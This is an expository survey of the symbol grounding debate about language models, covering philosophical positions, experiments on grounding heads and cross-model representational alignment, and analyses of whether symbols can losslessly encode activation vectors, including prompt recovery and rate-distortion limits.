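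So Harnad rejects the premise that a system can refer to things while depending entirely on other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière now acknowledge that this dependence is a substantial difference between models and animals, but they don't think it rules out reference. They reject Harnad's premise that a system must be able to recognise a thing to refer to it.

Harnad also disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière on the more basic question of what kind of meaning is at issue. He asks what words mean *to* the model, and in *Language Writ Large* he says that understanding has a felt side and that GPT-4 lacks it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether a state is about something when nobody is interpreting it. They call this intrinsic meaning, a term from Harnad's 1990 paper, though Harnad replied that he didn't really know what the term meant.

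### Floridi and colleagues: borrowing what people have grounded

The ban on built-in meanings that Taddeo and Floridi proposed in 2005 would exclude a language model because it is trained on other people's meaningful sentences. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reach a similar conclusion using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them.

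They compare two routes from a person's question to an answer. On the human route, the person consults texts and interprets them. On the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string. Both routes end in a set of propositions, and each proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it holds. Let *h* be the person's situation, meaning what they know and what they want to find out. The model's answer is sound if

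P<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(*h*)

Under this definition, a proposition that the person reads in the model's output is a hallucination if a well-informed person could not have drawn it from reliable texts. The definition therefore tests agreement with the texts, not truth. If a customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna correctly answers a question about programming, its answer is a hallucination because the company's documents don't cover programming.

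Another arrow in the diagram runs directly from people to the world and represents experience. The model's route has no such arrow. People have seen snow and written that it is white, and a model finds patterns in what they wrote. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded. In their view, a model inherits the results of grounding but does not possess grounding itself.

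The mathematics defines a reliable answer precisely, but it does not prove that models fail to refer, because Floridi and colleagues chose to leave the arrow out of their diagram for ordinary philosophical reasons. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the premise that inherited reference is not the model's own. They distinguish between needing people to acquire a meaning and needing people to interpret it afterwards. Children need other people to acquire meanings, but we still consider their words meaningful.

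Floridi and colleagues also argue that cameras and robots process representations of the world and do not experience it. But brains also process signals from the eyes and hands. The argument therefore depends on the claim that human perception is experience in a way that no current robot's perception is, which the diagram cannot establish.

### Cojocariu: selected for pleasing readers

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, challenges the second of the two conditions. Teleosemantics became credible through its account of animals such as frogs, whose internal states are selected by the same world they represent; a frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry. In fine-tuning, a judge scores text by comparing it with her own beliefs. The judge is connected to the world, but Cojocariu argues that the model's connection is only borrowed from hers, because training selects for text that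 satisfies judges.

This seems to me the best objection to the fine-tuning route.

If most judges believed that goldfish forget everything within seconds, training would reward the model for saying so, and the model's states would survive because of what the judges believe, not because of any facts about fish. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this difficulty by imagining judges who rank answers purely by their truth. They could reply that a model can't keep satisfying judges who check the facts unless it tracks the facts too. Frogs present a milder version of the problem, since one could describe their cells as detectors of small dark moving things.

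Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, because they stop firing when it is taken away. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no fire controls what the model does now. If settlers took a language model to Mars, their use of "outside" would soon change, because outside would be a lethal near-vacuum. The model might keep recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trained it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu compares such a model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

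The comparison doesn't quite support the conclusion. A map of Earth still represents Earth wherever anyone takes it. The example shows that the model has no live connection to its surroundings, but we refer to ancient cities without one. A defender of Cojocariu could answer that maps get their meaning from the people who make and read them, which is what Harnad originally argued about symbols.

Cojocariu agrees that adding a camera would not help, but for a different reason. In Cojocariu's view, grounding starts with an organism's own successive encounters with things that matter to it, and words attach to those encounters later. Training on huge batches of data, whether text or pictures, skips that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the premise that reference has to start with experience. The disagreement would be hard to settle by testing, because Cojocariu holds that no test conducted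 in language could tell a grounded system from a sufficiently skilled ungrounded one.

### Meaning without a link to things

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that words about the world need some connection to it. They appealed to conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. For example, understanding "bachelor" largely means knowing how it relates to "unmarried" and "male". A language model's vectors capture many such relations, so under this theory they capture an important part of meaning, whether or not they refer to anything.

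Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that relations among a model's representations are enough to give words meaning, except for words like "and". The same relations might hold among more than one set of things, which is a difficulty for any account based on structure alone. Floridi and colleagues grant that models have systematic relations among their representations but deny that these amount to human meaning, because human concepts get their roles partly from perception, action and social practice.

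Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to language models. The problem presupposes that meaning is a link between a word and a thing. Gubelmann follows Wittgenstein in holding that meaning is use within a practice that has norms, so models need no such link. As Floridi and colleagues report the argument, fine-tuning on human feedback brings models into such a practice. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, need fine-tuning to tie a model's states to the facts.

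Floridi and colleagues reject the premise that a model takes part in linguistic practices. A person who asserts that Paris is the capital of France can be asked for reasons and held responsible for the claim, whereas training only adjusts a model's weights. They conclude that people use models as tools within these practices. This reply assumes that participation requires conscious agency, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that reliably following the norms is enough.

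Even if some vectors refer, they may not refer to anything we have a word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that training could lead a model to track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't match human concepts. A direction that is most active for texts about dogs might then refer to something that includes most dogs, some wolves and a few kinds of sentence, and the label "dog" would be inaccurate.

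## Experiments on grounding in trained models

Philosophers disagree about what would connect a vector to the world, but researchers can test experimentally which of the proposed connections exist in a trained network and whether the network uses them.

### Giving one word two tokens

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on transcripts of adults and young children talking. The transcripts include notes on what is happening, such as "takes book from mother". They gave each word two tokens, an environmental token for when it appears in a note and a linguistic token for when somebody says it. The two tokens for "book", book<sub>ENV</sub> and book<sub>LAN</sub>, have unrelated entry numbers, so nothing links them before training.

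In one test, the note says that a child asked for a new book. The child then says "I love this", and the model predicts the next word. In the control version, the note mentions a toy instead. The researchers measured the surprisal of book<sub>LAN</sub> in both cases, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The grounding information gain is the difference:

gain = surprisal after the wrong note − surprisal after the right note

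If the model gave "book" a probability of 0.08 after the right note and 0.01 after the wrong one, the surprisals would be about 2.5 and 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and the gain would be 2.1. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 common nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as controls.

In Transformers, which have attention in every layer, the gain kept growing during training. A model could achieve some of this gain just by learning how often the two tokens occur near each other. Early in training, these counts predicted which words had the largest gains. Later they became less and less predictive while the gains kept growing, which suggests that the models had learned more than the counts.

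The attention part of a layer has several heads, and each can fetch different information from earlier positions. In one example, the note describes a child who painted a picture of a horse, and the child says "my favorite animal is the". Head 8 of layer 7 carries information from horse<sub>ENV</sub> to the last position, where it makes horse<sub>LAN</sub> more likely. Wu and colleagues call this an aggregate head. They found such heads mainly in the middle layers of a 12-layer model.

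To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero. In the model at 20,000 training steps, this raised the average surprisal of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads gave an average of 4.76. Zeroing another group of heads, which collect information at the environmental token in earlier layers, did no harm either.

Mamba-2, a newer design without attention, also learned the link, but LSTMs, an older design, barely did. An LSTM reads from left to right and compresses everything so far into a running state. Wu and colleagues attribute its failure to this compression and to its inability to look up earlier items by their content. The second reason is probably more important, since Mamba-2 also compresses the past into a fixed-size state.

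In this version of the experiment, both tokens are text. A model that connects book<sub>ENV</sub> to book<sub>LAN</sub> has learned something like an entry in a bilingual dictionary, and Harnad argued that such entries can't ground anything by themselves. Wu and colleagues accept that one can view the experiment as a study of how symbols connect to one another.

Another version of the experiment used photographs. DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, turned each photograph into a set of vectors, one per patch, which replaced the notes. For the control, an image generator repainted the part of the picture that contained the object. The gain was smaller but still grew with training. Switching off the heads that carried information from the object's patches to the word raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

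This is a better candidate for grounding. Repainting the object changes the model's prediction, so the model has a live connection to the picture, whereas Cojocariu objected that a language model has none to its surroundings. As with CLIP, it remains an open question whether the model's words therefore refer to books and horses. Training rewarded these models for predicting what people had said about photographs, and never for how they acted on an actual book or horse.

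### Comparing vectors from different models

Aggregate heads connect words to pictures inside one network. Other experiments compare networks that trained separately, to see whether a model of text and a model of images organise things in similar ways. The numbers themselves are no use for this, because each model has its own coordinates. Suppose two models have these vectors:

| Item | Model A | Model B |
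|---|---|---|
| cat | [1, 0] | [0, 1] |
| dog | [0.8, 0.6] | [−0.6, 0.8] |
| truck | [−0.6, 0.8] | [−0.8, −0.6] |

Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, so each word has a different vector in the two models. Each vector has length 1, so multiplying two of them entry by entry and adding the results gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In both models, the cosine similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, −0.6 for cat and truck, and 0 for dog and truck.

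In trained models, researchers can correlate the two lists of similarities, check whether items have the same nearest neighbours, or fit a rotation on some items and test it on others. In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score was the share of neighbours that the two sets had in common. Better language models scored higher. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a single model of reality, whatever data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

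Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, set out the mathematical argument behind the proposal. It relies on pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 5. If pictures and texts both recorded every event, one for one, each pair would have the same PMI in both, and models that learned these values perfectly would have vectors that differed only by a rotation. This is at best an idealisation, because real captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

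Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the agreement between vision and language models depends on the size of the image collection. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because there are hardly any other cars. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. DINOv2 and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 image-caption pairs, but 0.8% among 15 million. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62%.

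The agreement between text and images held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted a fixed 1% of the collection as neighbours, so the models seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. Longer captions increased the agreement only up to about 100–250 words. Recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge also match DINOv2 less closely than the trend reported by Huh and colleagues predicted, although that trend partly continues on two older language tests.

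These results count against a single shared model of reality, but text and image models still have a good deal of structure in common. Koepke and colleagues compared how the two kinds of model arranged the 1,000 classes in a standard set of photographs relative to one another. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. These classes correspond roughly to common nouns, so the shared structure could be fine enough to distinguish many nouns.

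Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models converge in how they process inputs but not in how they reason from them. It attributes part of the convergence to shared architecture, using models with random weights as a baseline. However, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) cites an experiment in which a vision model and a language model could caption images together after researchers trained a single linear map between them, leaving both models unchanged. This is hard to explain unless the two models' representations already had much in common, though training the map required images paired with text.

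### Translating vectors without a dictionary

Translating between the embeddings of two text models doesn't even require paired examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates embeddings of whole passages from one model's space to another's. It learns from a million vectors from each model, and the two sets come from different texts.

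Training pushes the translator to meet four conditions. Its output should be hard to distinguish from the target model's own vectors, as judged by a second network that learns to tell them apart. A vector translated to the other space and back should end up near where it started, and one encoded and decoded within its own space should come out nearly unchanged. The translation should also preserve the similarities between vectors.

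Jha and colleagues then checked whether each translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. Some of their models descend from the same earlier network, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs are a weak test of translation. For the other pairs, vec2vec was right in 82–100% of cases.

It did much worse on hospital records, which are unlike the questions and encyclopedia passages in its training data. For one pair of models, the translations were close to the correct vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, but identified the right record only 1% of the time.

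In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) repeated the main experiment with a much simpler method and got equal or better results. The method sorts the vectors in each space into clusters and measures how similar the clusters are to one another. It then looks for the pairing of clusters that best aligns the two sets of similarities, as one might match two unlabelled maps by the distances between their cities. From this rough pairing it fits a transformation that is nearly a rotation, and improves it by repeatedly matching translated vectors with their closest neighbours. It needs about 60,000 vectors instead of two million and runs on an ordinary processor. Its success suggests that the spaces of these text models differ mainly by a rotation.

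Translation without a dictionary does not by itself solve the problem of the learner with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Harnad had allowed for something similar when he said that cryptologists can decipher an unknown language because they already know another. Jha and colleagues worried that someone who stole a database of vectors could translate them into the space of a familiar model and work out what the original emails were about. This would work because the familiar model connects its vectors to English, which the thief understands. Without such a reader, vec2vec has only shown that two text models have the same internal structure, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to models that share a type of data and a training objective.

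### Moving a word into a model that sees

Similar structure could also exist without affecting what either model does. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, therefore took vectors from one model and tested their effects in another. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. If the matrix J describes the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer, and u is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, the direction is

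v = J<sup>T</sup>u

They fitted one rotation from these directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, to the corresponding directions in Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. The 1,446 words used for the fit did not include "dog" or "elephant". They then subtracted Llama's dog direction from its elephant direction, rotated the result, and added it to Qwen3-VL's vectors for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

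The effect was also local. The researchers put two copies of a photograph side by side and altered the vectors for only one half. Across four source models and 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL named the new object in the altered half in 92% of tests, compared with 0.05% when they altered nothing.

Qwen3-VL had trained on pictures paired with text, which might explain why the rotation worked. Murphy and Brostow also tried 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes without seeing any text. The rotated word vectors raised the score of the right class in every combination of models, but only 23% as much as the classifier's own vectors did. About two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related classes. In the other direction, from classifier to language model, the figure was 20% instead of 23%. Vision models that had learned without class labels showed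 no such alignment.

The failure without labels matters for grounding because the classifiers had been given human categories. They never saw a word, but people had chosen the 1,000 classes, the same categories that nouns express, and decided which photographs belonged in each. The researchers also needed several hundred class names to fit the rotation.

Even so, the experiment gives stronger evidence than a similarity score, because Llama's elephant direction came from text alone, yet after a rotation fitted on other words it could change Qwen3-VL's output about what was in a photograph. The match is only approximate, since the similarities among Qwen3-VL's directions had a correlation of 0.33 with those among the language models' directions. The result also doesn't settle whether the direction is already about elephants in Llama, because the photograph and the vectors that depend on it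 are in Qwen3-VL.

### Whether alignment could solve the grounding problem

Ramidi and Scharp think that findings of this kind point to a solution. Their representational alignment hypothesis is that separately trained embeddings of text, images, sound and brain activity share a common structure. The evidence they collect varies a lot in strength. Schnaus and colleagues matched image classes to words with no paired examples and classified 51.1% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. But another group compared word embeddings with electrical activity in the brains of people listening to stories and found average correlations below 0.1.

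Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic version of the hypothesis, which holds that the shared structure is the structure of fundamental reality. In English, the vector for "dragon" is close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese words are arranged the same way, but the two languages cannot have converged on real dragons, because dragons do not exist.

Ramidi and Scharp explain the common structure by its causes. People experience mountains, trails and tents together, so they mention and photograph them together, which gives texts and images similar patterns. On this view, a model's words have meaning when their patterns of co-occurrence match the patterns among things and were "caused in the right way". Ramidi and Scharp present this as a sketch, not a full theory.

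They also use it to answer the octopus argument. An octopus with a camera could make its own image embeddings and search for a transformation that lines them up with the castaways' words. It could then work out which word goes with coconuts and even generate a picture of one, without ever having seen a coconut.

This octopus, however, has a camera, unlike Bender and Koller's. It would learn from the transformation which words go with which images, but it would learn what the words refer to only if its images already represented things in the world. The phrase "in the right way" also leaves unexplained what Harnad had wanted defenders of symbolic AI to explain.

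It is also unclear what alignment contributes to solving the grounding problem. If a causal history linking mountains to the word "mountain" is enough for the word to refer, a text model has that history whether or not any vision model has a similar structure. Alignment would be evidence that this history had shaped the model, but it wouldn't be what makes the word refer. The dragon example supports this reading, because there is alignment even though there are no dragons to refer to.

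Ramidi and Scharp themselves raise two other doubts. Common training methods may push any data towards a similar geometry. Cameras and microphones also record the light and sound that humans can detect, so pictures and recordings may agree with texts partly because people made all of them for people.

### What text leaves out of a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people. They used existing human ratings of about 4,442 words and gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions the human raters had answered. Some questions were not about a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a flower is or how easy it is to imagine. Others were about how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

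People disagree about such things, so the researchers used the agreement between one person and another as the standard. They counted the comparisons in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than another person would:

| Type of feature | Comparisons that met the standard |
|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

All six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4, which also met the standard on all seven non-sensorimotor features. GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone. To see whether images made the difference, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each feature was related to vision in the human ratings. The more closely a feature was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation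 in improvement across features, and for 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM.

These models differ in much more than visual training, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. But a general increase in ability would not obviously improve the features related to vision more than the others. Those features did improve more in both companies' models, which is some evidence that images helped.

Another experiment makes the ratings harder to interpret. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model that also accepts images. The model's ratings of how visual each word is had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, so visual training doesn't guarantee human-like answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on human ratings, without any new sights, sounds or movements. On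 a separate set of English words, the correlation between the model's overall pattern of similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.577. Training on questions and answers about the same kinds of features helped far less, so much of the improvement depended on practising the rating task.

A high score therefore doesn't require any contact with what the words refer to, beyond what people put into their ratings. A low score doesn't prove that reference has failed, either. Someone born without a sense of smell might give unusual ratings for "rose" and still use the word to refer to roses.

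## What "without loss" can mean

Even if nobody can settle what a vector refers to, we can ask whether a structure of symbols could replace it without loss. The answer depends on what the replacement has to preserve. There are at least five possibilities, and a method can preserve one while losing another.

### Five tests

Suppose one program turns a vector into symbols, and another rebuilds a vector from the symbols alone. *Exact recovery* requires the rebuilt vector to match the original in every number. This is what "lossless" means for a compressed file, and it doesn't otherwise constrain the symbols. Morse code, one of the mappings Conklin (2025) mentions in *Information Structure in Mappings*, preserves every letter exactly. But the codes for B (− · · ·) and P (· − − ·), which sound alike, differ in three of their four marks.

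*Preserved similarity and structure* requires nearby items to stay close together and relations, such as the step from "king" to "queen", to stay the same. This is a separate goal from keeping the numbers accurate. Ferrone and Zanzotto sort methods for shrinking vectors by whether they preserve statistical properties, such as variance, or topological ones, such as which items are nearest neighbours. Rotating every vector by 90 degrees meets the requirement because it preserves all distances and angles, but the network that has to use the rotated vectors would process them incorrectly. If "cat" is [1, 0] and "truck" is [−0.6, 0.8], the rotated "cat" is [0, 1], which is closer to the original "truck" than to the original "cat".

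*Preserved behaviour* requires the network to behave the same way when the rebuilt vector replaces the original. For example, a model might read "Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal. The tallest is" and give "Ann" a probability of 97%. After the last layer, the vector at the final position affects only the scores for the next token. A code that recorded only those scores would therefore preserve behaviour, even though nobody could work out from them that Ben is taller than Cal.

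*Preserved inference* requires that whatever follows from the original content also follows from the symbols, by rules that depend only on the symbols' shape. The symbols taller(a, b) and taller(b, c) meet this requirement because a simple rule derives taller(a, c) from them. But they could equally describe three towers, so they don't preserve the information that the original content was about Ann, Ben and Cal.

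*Preserved reference* requires the symbols to be about the same things as the vector. The name "Ann" could pass this test while discarding everything else the vector encoded about her. The five tests therefore can't be ordered so that passing one means passing all those below it. Exact recovery does guarantee the same behaviour, because the network receives an identical vector, but most other combinations of passes and failures are possible.

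### Scores for an imperfect copy

Few short codes recover a vector exactly, so researchers measure how close the copy comes. The fraction of variance explained compares the copy's error with the error of always guessing the average vector:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance from original to copy) / (average squared distance from original to the average vector)

If the originals lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean, and the copies lie at an average squared distance of 10 from the originals, the score is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. Perfect copies score 1, and copies that are less accurate than using the mean for every vector score below 0.

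The other common score measures behaviour. A language model's prediction loss is the average surprisal of the correct next token, so a lower loss is better. Researchers run the model on the same texts three times: unaltered, with the copies in place of the original vectors, and with something uninformative in their place, such as zeros or the average vector. Then

share of loss recovered = (loss with uninformative vectors − loss with copies) / (loss with uninformative vectors − unaltered loss)

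If the loss is 10 with the uninformative vectors, 3.35 with the copies and 3 for the unaltered model, the share is (10 − 3.35) / (10 − 3), or 95%. This percentage makes the copies look better than they are, because the baseline is a badly damaged model. If the losses use natural logarithms, a rise from 3 to 3.35 means that the model gives the correct token about 30% less probability on geometric average.

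The two scores can also disagree completely. Suppose 99% of the variance lies along a direction that has no effect on the network's answer, and 1% along a direction that determines it. A copy that keeps only the first direction explains 99% of the variance but ruins the network's behaviour, while a copy that keeps only the second explains 1% and leaves the behaviour unchanged. A high score on one measure therefore doesn't imply a high score on the other, either for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors, or for natural language autoencoders, which describe it in text.

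### Exact recovery is cheap

A vector stored in a computer is already discrete. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each vector is a string of 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 zeros and ones. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry almost 17 bits, and a text of nearly 3,900 tokens could encode the whole vector. The text would be gibberish, but the vector could be recovered from it exactly.

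A lookup table allows much shorter names. Someone who records a million activations can number them, and two tokens are more than enough to write any number up to a million. But the table has to store 65,536 bits for each entry, and it can't name an activation that isn't in it. A table could in principle name every possible state, but it would need 2<sup>65,536</sup> entries, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

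These names are discrete and arbitrary, as symbols should be, but they don't form a symbol system in Harnad's sense. If state 48,213 stands for "cats chase dogs", no part of that name stands for cats, and no rule applied to its digits produces the name for "dogs chase cats". Anyone who claims that symbols can capture a vector "without loss" therefore needs to say more than that the vector can be recovered.

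### Different prompts get different vectors

The prompt that produced an activation vector is a more natural exact code for it than a serial number. Anyone who has the model can run the prompt again and get the same vector. Recovering the prompt from the vector is less obviously possible, because some steps inside a language model map many inputs to the same output. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a vector before rescaling it, so [1, 3] and [5, 7] produce the same output.

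Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard language models nevertheless give every prompt its own vector. A mapping is injective if different inputs always have different outputs. The theorem concerns the last layer's vector at the final position, and covers all prompts up to some maximum length. It assumes that the weights start at random values and that every part of the network is a real-analytic function, which is a very smooth kind of function. The proof goes roughly as follows:

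1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic too, so either it is zero for all weights, or the weights that make it zero fill no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area.
2. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that keep the two prompts apart. If the prompts first differ at the third token, for example, one attention head can copy information from the third position to the last.
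3. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same vector, as an infinitely sharp dart has zero probability of hitting the line.
4. A step of training stretches and bends the space of weights, but it doesn't flatten a region with volume into one without any. So the probability remains zero after any finite number of steps.
5. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

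The researchers also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the vectors at every position in one layer. It relies on each vector depending only on the tokens up to that position. To recover "Cats chase", it tries tokens in the first position until the model produces the recorded first vector. It then tries tokens after "Cats" until the second vector matches. This takes at most one pass through the vocabulary per position, and usually far less, because the algorithm uses gradients (which show how a small change to the input would affect the error) to choose which tokens to try first.

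SIPIT recovered every token in a test of 100 prompts of 20 tokens for GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the released program on 100 other prompts in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) and also recovered all of them. Their own slower method adjusts a continuous vector and chooses a token only at the end. It recovered 97.5% of prompts exactly with its most thorough settings. Its errors were mostly common function words, which have many close neighbours in the embedding table.

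The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it. One can convert activations into readable symbols, although their individual numbers have no clear meaning. In Ferrone and Zanzotto's terms, activations are decodable but not human-interpretable.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when researchers fail to find a fact about the prompt in an activation, the information is still there. That is right, but it might be in a form that the rest of the network cannot use. The theorem also holds for the random weights a network has before training, and such a network cannot have organised the content of a prompt in a useful way. So injectivity is evidence that the prompt can be recovered exactly, but not evidence of the other kinds of preservation.

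### How the theorem fits with finite precision

The proof is about real numbers, which have unlimited decimal places. On an actual computer, simple counting shows that the theorem cannot hold for all long prompts. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are strings of 65,536 bits, so if a model like Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of that length, some of them must share a final vector. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derive a general limit of this kind. If a model's vectors have *d* numbers and lie within a radius *r*, and the model cannot register differences smaller than *ε*, then it can tell apart at most

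(1 + 2*r*/*ε*)<sup>*dm*</sup>

inputs made of *m* vectors. They use this to prove that, beyond a certain length, no prompt of a given size can make the model produce most sequences of tokens.

Models seem to use only a small part of this capacity. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) searched for an input vector that would make an unaltered model write out a chosen text. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose with at least 99% accuracy, but only 792 tokens of random words. The model can predict much of ordinary prose without the vector, which by the researchers' measure supplied just under 5,000 bits, less than a tenth of the 65,536 bits it can hold. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), links this kind of compression to a loss of capability, so a vector that lets the model recite a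 text may be a poor substitute for the text in other tasks.

Rounding can also merge fairly short prompts if they are repetitive. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a string of ones with the same string plus an extra one. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the two final vectors get arbitrarily close as the string grows. With around 50 digits, the difference in Google's Gemma 7B was near the limit of the machine's precision. This is compatible with injectivity, since the vectors can get arbitrarily close without being equal, but rounding will eventually make them the same. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

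Ordinary text has caused no such trouble. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts in pairs, about five billion pairs for each model, and found no two alike. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair were 0.62 apart. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out how much rounding such a gap can withstand. If the program rounds each number to the nearest multiple of *δ*, no number moves by more than *δ*/2, so a vector of *d* numbers moves by at most √*d* × *δ*/2. Two vectors at a distance *m* cannot meet if each moves less than *m*/2, so rounding is safe whenever

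*δ* < *m* / √*d*

For a gap of 0.62 and 4,096 numbers, any step below about 0.0097 is safe.

In von Strauss's tests, rounding activations to 8 bits per number merged no prompts, but rounding to 4 bits merged 1,713 pairs in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the deeper layers. The largest value in each layer set the size of the rounding steps, and a few extreme values can make the steps too coarse for everything else. There was no shortage of codes, since even 4 bits per number allow 2<sup>16,384</sup> different vectors. For realistic prompts, whether a vector identifies its prompt depends on how far apart the vectors are compared with the rounding steps, and at 8 or 16 bits they have been far enough apart in every test.

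### A short code is costly

A description of an activation in a sentence or two contains far fewer than 65,536 bits. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives a limit on how accurately the activation could be reconstructed from such a description. Assume that each number in the vector follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance *σ*². The code uses *R* bits for each number, and *D* is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

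1. *R* bits can reduce our uncertainty about a number by at most *R* bits.
2. Before we read the code, the uncertainty about a Gaussian number, measured by its entropy, is ½ log<sub>2</sub>(2π*eσ*²).
3. Afterwards, the only uncertainty left is about the error. For a given average square *D*, a Gaussian error has the highest entropy, so the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log<sub>2</sub>(2π*eD*).
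4. The code must therefore reduce the uncertainty by at least the difference, which is ½ log<sub>2</sub>(*σ*²/*D*), and *R* cannot be smaller than that.

Solving for *D* gives the smallest possible error:

*D* = *σ*² · 2<sup>−2*R*</sup>

Each extra bit per number cuts the error to a quarter. Now take a vector of 4,096 such numbers that are independent and have equal variance, which engineers call white. A code of *B* bits in total has *B*/4,096 bits for each number, so it can explain at most 1 − 2<sup>−2*B*/4,096</sup> of the variance. With 17 bits per token, the limits are:

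| Tokens in the description | Bits | Most variance it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 170 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 850 | 25% |
| 200 | 3,400 | 68% |
| 400 | 6,800 | 90% |
| 800 | 13,600 | 99% |

No choice of words could beat these limits for white vectors, and readable English would do much worse, because grammar and sense rule out most strings of tokens. The exact form of the limit depends on the distribution. *TurboQuant* (2025) derived a limit for fixed-length vectors that point in random directions. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) showed that the derivation had used an entropy that doesn't apply to such vectors, and replaced *b* (bits per number) in the exponent with *bd*/(*d* − 1). For *d* = 4,096, that changes the exponent by about 0.02%.

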